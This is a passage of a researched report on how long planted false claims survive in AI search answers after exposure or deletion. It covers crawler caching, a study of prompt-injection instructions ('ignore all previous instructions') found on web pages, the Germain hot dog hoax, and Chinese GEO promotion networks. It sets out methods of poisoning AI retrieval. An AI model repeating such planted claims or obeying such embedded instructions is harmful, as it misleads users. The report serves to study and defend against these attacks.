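Liu and colleagues left their 27 articles online for 11 days, then deleted them all and kept asking the same questions daily for four more days. Citations fell, but Doubao still cited the deleted articles on the Cactus Gravity Protocol on days 12 to 15, and several other engines continued to cite deleted articles at a low level.

The articles on the programmer debate were no longer cited by day 12. Qwen cited the keyboard articles before the deletion, and Yuanbao and Doubao cited them afterward.

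Qwen may drop deleted pages faster than Doubao does. It cited the debate articles in 29% of its answers during the first week, but in none of the 20 answers after the deletion. If the rate had stayed at 29% and answers were independent, the chance of that would be about one in 800, so luck is unlikely to explain it. Qwen apparently stopped citing the keyboard articles as well. Both results would follow if Qwen removes a deleted page within about a day, whereas Doubao keeps one for at least four days.

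Yuanbao cited none of the keyboard articles in the first week. It may have begun citing them between days 8 and 11, while they were still online. If it began later, it first cited them after they had been deleted.

Four days is a minimum for Doubao, because it was still citing the articles when the measurements ended. The daily counts measure citations, so they don't show how many of the later answers repeated a marker.

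These articles were easy to remove because the researchers controlled every account and wanted them gone. The PedoSAT posts they bought for $14 were on the vendor's accounts, so they asked the vendor and the publishing platforms to delete them and recorded which posts remained reachable. A company that paid for a false claim and later regretted it would also have to rely on the vendor and the platforms to remove it.

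### Why a stored copy can outlive its page

An engine that answers from an index can keep citing a deleted page until a crawler revisits the address, gets an error and updates the index. The engine may also keep search results or page text in a separate cache that it refreshes on its own schedule. Liu and colleagues suggest both explanations for the leftover citations, but they observed the engines from outside and could not tell which applied. If an engine opened the page again before answering, it would detect the deletion.

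A citation to a deleted page is harder to check than one to a page that is still online. A reader who follows the link finds an error message and may not realize that the author withdrew the claim.

A claim published on many pages should also take longer to disappear. Suppose a crawler returns to each page at random times, on average every R days, and the engine drops a deleted page at the crawler's first return. The chance that at least one of n deleted pages is still stored after t days is

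P(at least one copy left) = 1 − (1 − e^(−t/R))ⁿ

With a made-up R of 10 days, the stored copy of a single page has a 67% chance of lasting four days and a 5% chance of lasting 30. For nine pages, the number of articles the Fudan team published on each topic, the chance that at least one copy remains is over 99.9% after four days and 37% after 30. The formula treats the crawler's visits to different pages as independent. It also leaves out copies on other people's sites, which the author can't delete.

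A site owner can speed up the process by reporting the deletion, for example through IndexNow. Owners can use Google's Removals tool to hide their own pages from Google's results for about six months, and anyone can use a separate form to report that a page in the results has changed or disappeared. To remove a page from ChatGPT's search answers, an owner can block OpenAI's search crawler, and the block takes effect in about a day.

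These routes do little to help the victim if the author of a false claim leaves it online. The victim can ask the hosting platform to take the page down, or can report it to Google as spam. Google says it uses such reports to improve its spam detection, but that does not commit it to removing the reported page.

### Planted text that nobody removes

Nobody seems to have tracked a large sample of planted false claims to see how long they stay online. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) provides a rough substitute. It covers a different kind of planted text, hidden or visible instructions to AI systems, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses that Common Crawl had archived in October 2025 and confirmed such instructions on 9,676 pages.

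To find out how old the instructions were, the researchers looked up earlier copies of these pages in the Internet Archive, which stores dated snapshots of websites.

| Time before October 2025 | Pages with an archived copy | Copies that already contained an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 93.1% |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 77.3% |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 65.8% |

About two thirds of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already had an instruction then. The share of all planted texts that last a year could be lower, because a search on a single date mostly finds texts that last. Suppose people plant ten texts every month that stay up for one month and ten that stay up for 24. The web would then hold 10 of the short-lived texts and 240 of the long-lived ones at any time. A researcher who looked on one day would conclude that 96% of planted texts last two years, although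 only half do.

In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues reopened the pages that had contained an instruction in their ordinary HTML. About 34% of those instructions were gone, because someone had taken down a listing, changed a form or removed the text. Some sites may instead have shown the automated browser a different page, although the researchers rechecked by hand.

About 66% of such texts were still present three months later, while 93% had already been present three months earlier. These shares would be roughly equal if people added and removed such texts at a steady rate. One likely reason for the gap is that the check three months back included instructions in HTTP headers, the information a server sends with a page. A site operator sets these once for many pages and may then forget them.

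Planted false claims may disappear sooner than these instructions. Site operators had placed 81% of the instructions found in Common Crawl on their own sites, and under 2% were in comments or other user posts. Moderators may delete a false claim on Reddit or Zhihu, and readers can see and report it, whereas most of the instructions were invisible to human readers. Still, the study shows that unwanted text can stay on the web for a long time when nobody has a reason to look for it.

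There is less evidence on how long planted claims remain in AI answers than on how long they remain online. IT时报 (IT Times), a Chinese technology newspaper, described a security tester who had invented a brand and published material about it. DeepSeek, Doubao and Wenxin all placed the brand among their top three recommendations. When he searched again more than a month later, he found it still near the top. The newspaper doesn't report how many questions or answers there were, and the result is the tester's own account.

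### A site that Google dropped

If a site stays online, ChatGPT can keep fetching its pages after Google demotes it. In the StateGlobe test, a new domain published about 50,000 pages of invented statistics, and its visibility in Google collapsed. Seven months later, according to Peec AI, the program that fetches pages for ChatGPT's users still made about 72,000 requests to the site in 30 days, and more than 370 other sites linked to it.

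The requests come to 2,400 a day, but only about 1.4 a month for each page. ChatGPT also fetched tens of thousands of pages in four weeks from Glasp, the much more ordinary site that Watanabe and Nakayashiki studied. More importantly, a model may open a page without citing it, so the requests don't measure how many users received a false statistic. They do show that ChatGPT could still find the pages after Google had largely stopped showing them.

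The links may matter more in the long run. If another site copies an invented figure, an engine can cite the copy, so the claim no longer depends on the original domain. But some of the links may come from automated directories or articles about the test, so the number of links doesn't measure how many writers believed the figures.

Peec AI sells software that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, so it benefits if customers believe that visibility in ChatGPT is separate from visibility in Google and needs its own monitoring. That is a reason to check its interpretation, but the basic result is plausible because ChatGPT does not depend on Google's index alone.

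### What Google and DeepSeek changed

Google responded to attacks like these on May 15, 2026, by rewording the introduction to its spam policies. According to Search Engine Land, the old definition of spam covered techniques used to deceive users or to get content ranked highly. The new one adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search".

Google's changelog describes the edit as a clarification that its policies apply to all of Google Search, including AI responses (PPC Land, 2026). *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports Google's position that it was already enforcing these rules. If so, they were in force in February, when Germain's page reached AI Overviews within a day. The edit makes it clearer to site owners what Google may punish, but it is no reason to expect Google to catch more of it.

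Google mainly penalizes sites. It says that a site that breaks its policies may rank lower or disappear from its results, either through automated systems or after a human review. Google's page on spam updates says that a site that then fixes the violations may recover only once the automated systems learn "over a period of months" that it complies. A clinic that depends on its own website could therefore lose months of business, while an operator who can replace a domain for about $30 loses much less.

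A site penalty also works poorly against posts on large platforms. Google can't reasonably demote all of YouTube because of one account, so it has to find the individual video or wait for YouTube to remove it. A penalty in Google also doesn't apply to engines that use another index.

Five months later, on October 17, DeepSeek opened its search engine to developers and promised its own filter for search spam, GEO manipulation and low-quality AI-written text, according to a column on the news site China.com. The columnist added that announcing a filter does not mean it can recognize all manipulation. *DeepSeek Opens Its In-House Search Engine To Developers* (Southern, 2026) reports that each search result carries an authority tier for the individual page.

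An outside test suggests that the tier depends more on the site than on the page. In *I tested DeepSeek’s new search API*, Mohanadasan (2026) spent eight cents on queries and found that the authority score behaved like a score for the whole host. Every page returned from his own site had a score of 1, the lowest he saw. Software registries and app stores outranked his tools on most of the queries he had built them for. Mohanadasan advises companies on search visibility and was judging the ranking of his own work, so he had a stake in the result.

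If authority depends on the host, the filter would hold back pages on unknown blogs, whether false or honest. It would do less against a false post on a respected platform, where GEO vendors already publish.

No one has tested whether the filter shortens the life of a planted claim. A low rate of manipulated citations in DeepSeek would not prove that it does, because DeepSeek had cited none of the Fudan team's articles in April, six months before the announcement. Tang and colleagues found that, of nine assistants, DeepSeek cited the lowest share of pages linked to the promotional network, 5% by their broadest count. But they asked their questions between October 13 and 24, both before and after the announcement. A useful test would have been to ask DeepSeek the same questions before and after the filter took effect, while the planted pages stayed online.

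### How earlier spammers responded to seizures and demotion

Search spammers have long faced such measures. *Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) followed 52 campaigns that sold counterfeit luxury goods through manipulated search results, using eight months of data on searches for 16 brands. The sellers typically used one set of websites to rank in Google and redirected visitors from those to a separate set of shop websites.

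This division protected sellers when a brand owner got a court order to seize a shop's domain, because the ranking pages stayed in Google's results and the seller could redirect them to a new shop. Google's demotions targeted the ranking pages themselves. Wang and colleagues concluded that both measures could hurt a campaign, but in practice were too slow and reached too few sites to stop the trade.

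Leontiadis, Moore and Christin (2014) examined more than 5 million search results in *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* to study a similar trade, in which criminals broke into high-ranking websites and redirected visitors to the sites of paying customers, such as unlicensed pharmacies. The median time to clean a hacked site fell from around 30 days in 2010 to around 15 days by late 2013, but the number of separate infections rose considerably over the same period. The share of results that led to such redirects grew from about 30% in late 2010 to a peak of nearly 60% in late 2012.

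Individual pages therefore lasted half as long, while the operations behind them grew. An attacker who can replace pages cheaply can respond to faster removal by planting more of them. GEO vendors can do much the same, since many of their accounts are short-lived anyway. The comparison is imperfect because the older spammers needed people to click through to a shop, whereas a planted claim can mislead people who read only the AI answer.

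### The hot dog claim after its exposure

Germain's invented title is the best documented case of what happens to a planted claim after it is exposed, although the evidence is scattered questions from journalists and readers. His February 2026 BBC article explained the trick, and other outlets soon repeated the story.

Gizmodo then asked Google which tech journalists could eat the most hot dogs. The AI Overview replied that no prominent ones were known for competitive hot dog eating. When pressed, it mentioned a "misinformation case" but did not name Germain or link to his page or his BBC article. ChatGPT first listed hypothetical champions, with the journalist Kara Swisher at the top. Asked for real information, it named Germain, called his title fake, and linked to his page and several reports about it.

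But the claim had not disappeared everywhere. The newsletter The Donut (2026) reported on February 24 that the trick had still worked in AI Overviews late the previous night, after several articles had explained it. The next day, an anonymous commenter on Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) quoted a Grok answer describing Germain as the "current reigning (and self-proclaimed) champion", followed by a statement that he had published a deliberately fake article.

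Google's answer had changed by May 27. In a radio interview with Germain that day, transcribed in On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, the host asked Google which tech journalist was the best hot dog eater. Google answered that the idea was a deliberate internet hoax and cited Germain.

Germain told the host that the false answer had lasted "weeks" and that it changed shortly after he contacted Google, before his BBC article came out. This conflicts with The Donut's later observation, but the two accounts could both be right if the answer depended on the wording of the question or varied between runs. When Grossman and colleagues tested AI Overviews, identical queries produced somewhat different sources. A claim like this probably appears in a gradually falling share of answers rather than vanishing on a particular day. To measure that, someone would have had to ask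 the same questions many times a day from February onward.

The cause of the change is also uncertain. Google may have intervened manually after Germain contacted the company. The engines' answers may also have changed automatically, because the exposure produced many articles calling the claim false, where previously only his page had covered the subject. ChatGPT's links to those articles fit this second explanation.

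Few planted claims would get the attention that Germain's did. He confessed, contacted the companies and attracted international coverage. A supplement seller who planted a false claim would do none of this, and journalists can't correct a claim they never hear about. Germain told On Point that on the day Google updated its policy, he found someone else using the same trick.

His page also illustrates a problem with measuring persistence. Grok's answer repeated his invented score of 7.5 hot dogs but described his article as fake. A program that searched for the score as a marker would count that answer as evidence that the claim had survived. Counting citations can mislead in the same way, because ChatGPT linked to his page while dismissing its contents. After a claim has been exposed, researchers need to record whether each answer presents the claim as true, doubtful or false.

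Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, has started collecting data that could show the effect of exposure more reliably. Since February, its reporters have asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about a claim just before publishing their fact check, which provides a baseline that the hot dog case lacks. Asking the same question repeatedly after publication, and doing the same for similar unchecked claims, would show how much of any improvement came from the fact check.

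### The Chinese promotion business after the broadcast

In China, the March 2026 broadcast about the Apollo-9 wristband exposed a whole trade. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, then began a campaign against the misuse of AI applications. According to Tang and colleagues, the regulator classed malicious GEO marketing as a form of AI data poisoning in its second bulletin, in September. They note that these actions target individual vendors and articles, not the networks that produce such articles in bulk.

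In June, Beijing Youth Daily found that the business had continued and that the broadcast had made it better known. Some vendors that used to offer to influence a model's answers now described their service as "source management" or more accurate recognition of a brand. An industry association official told the newspaper that clients had become clearer about wanting AI to mention them favorably and, ideally, to keep doing so.

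Tang and colleagues could observe how the promotional network they had mapped reacted to the broadcast, because the Bilibili accounts dated all their articles. The share of placements titled as rankings, the format shown in the broadcast, fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% by September 2026. The share titled with a buyer's question, such as which brand of liver tablets to choose, rose from 14% to 22%. The number of accounts that published placements each month did not fall after the broadcast.

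Much of the change came from a minority of accounts. Among the 135 accounts with at least 20 placements both before and after the broadcast, rankings fell from 54% to 40% of combined output. Although 81 of these accounts (60%) used fewer rankings afterward, the median account changed little.

The campaign for the bicycle maker that the network called "king" changed abruptly in early September, not in March. Rankings made up 87 of its 118 placements from March to August, but only 9 of 80 in the first days of September. Most of the other 71 were supposed corrections that used public distrust of AI answers to promote the same company. They warned readers that rankings or AI answers were misleading and then gave the company's "real" standing.

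The operators do not seem to have changed. Of the 27 accounts that posted the new titles, 16 had posted rankings for the bicycle maker in August. The switch came around the time of the regulator's September bulletin, but Tang and colleagues caution that they can't link the two. Clients may have ordered a different kind of article. Part of the decline in rankings since December may likewise have had nothing to do with the broadcast.

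The older claim still appeared in answers after the campaign changed its titles. Wenxin gave its "one king and four queens" answers about road bikes in October, seven months after the broadcast. Of the 98 references for those answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. The network did not have to keep publishing rankings, because its earlier articles were still available to cite.

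Regulators may find it hard to act on such an answer. Lian Yunbo, an AI specialist at a government research institute, told Beijing Youth Daily that an answer may be skewed one day and normal the next, which makes evidence hard to collect and reproduce. He also warned that models may retrieve planted articles, or learn from them in training, and produce new text that later models treat as further support for the claim. Deleting all the original articles would not remove a claim that had spread this way.
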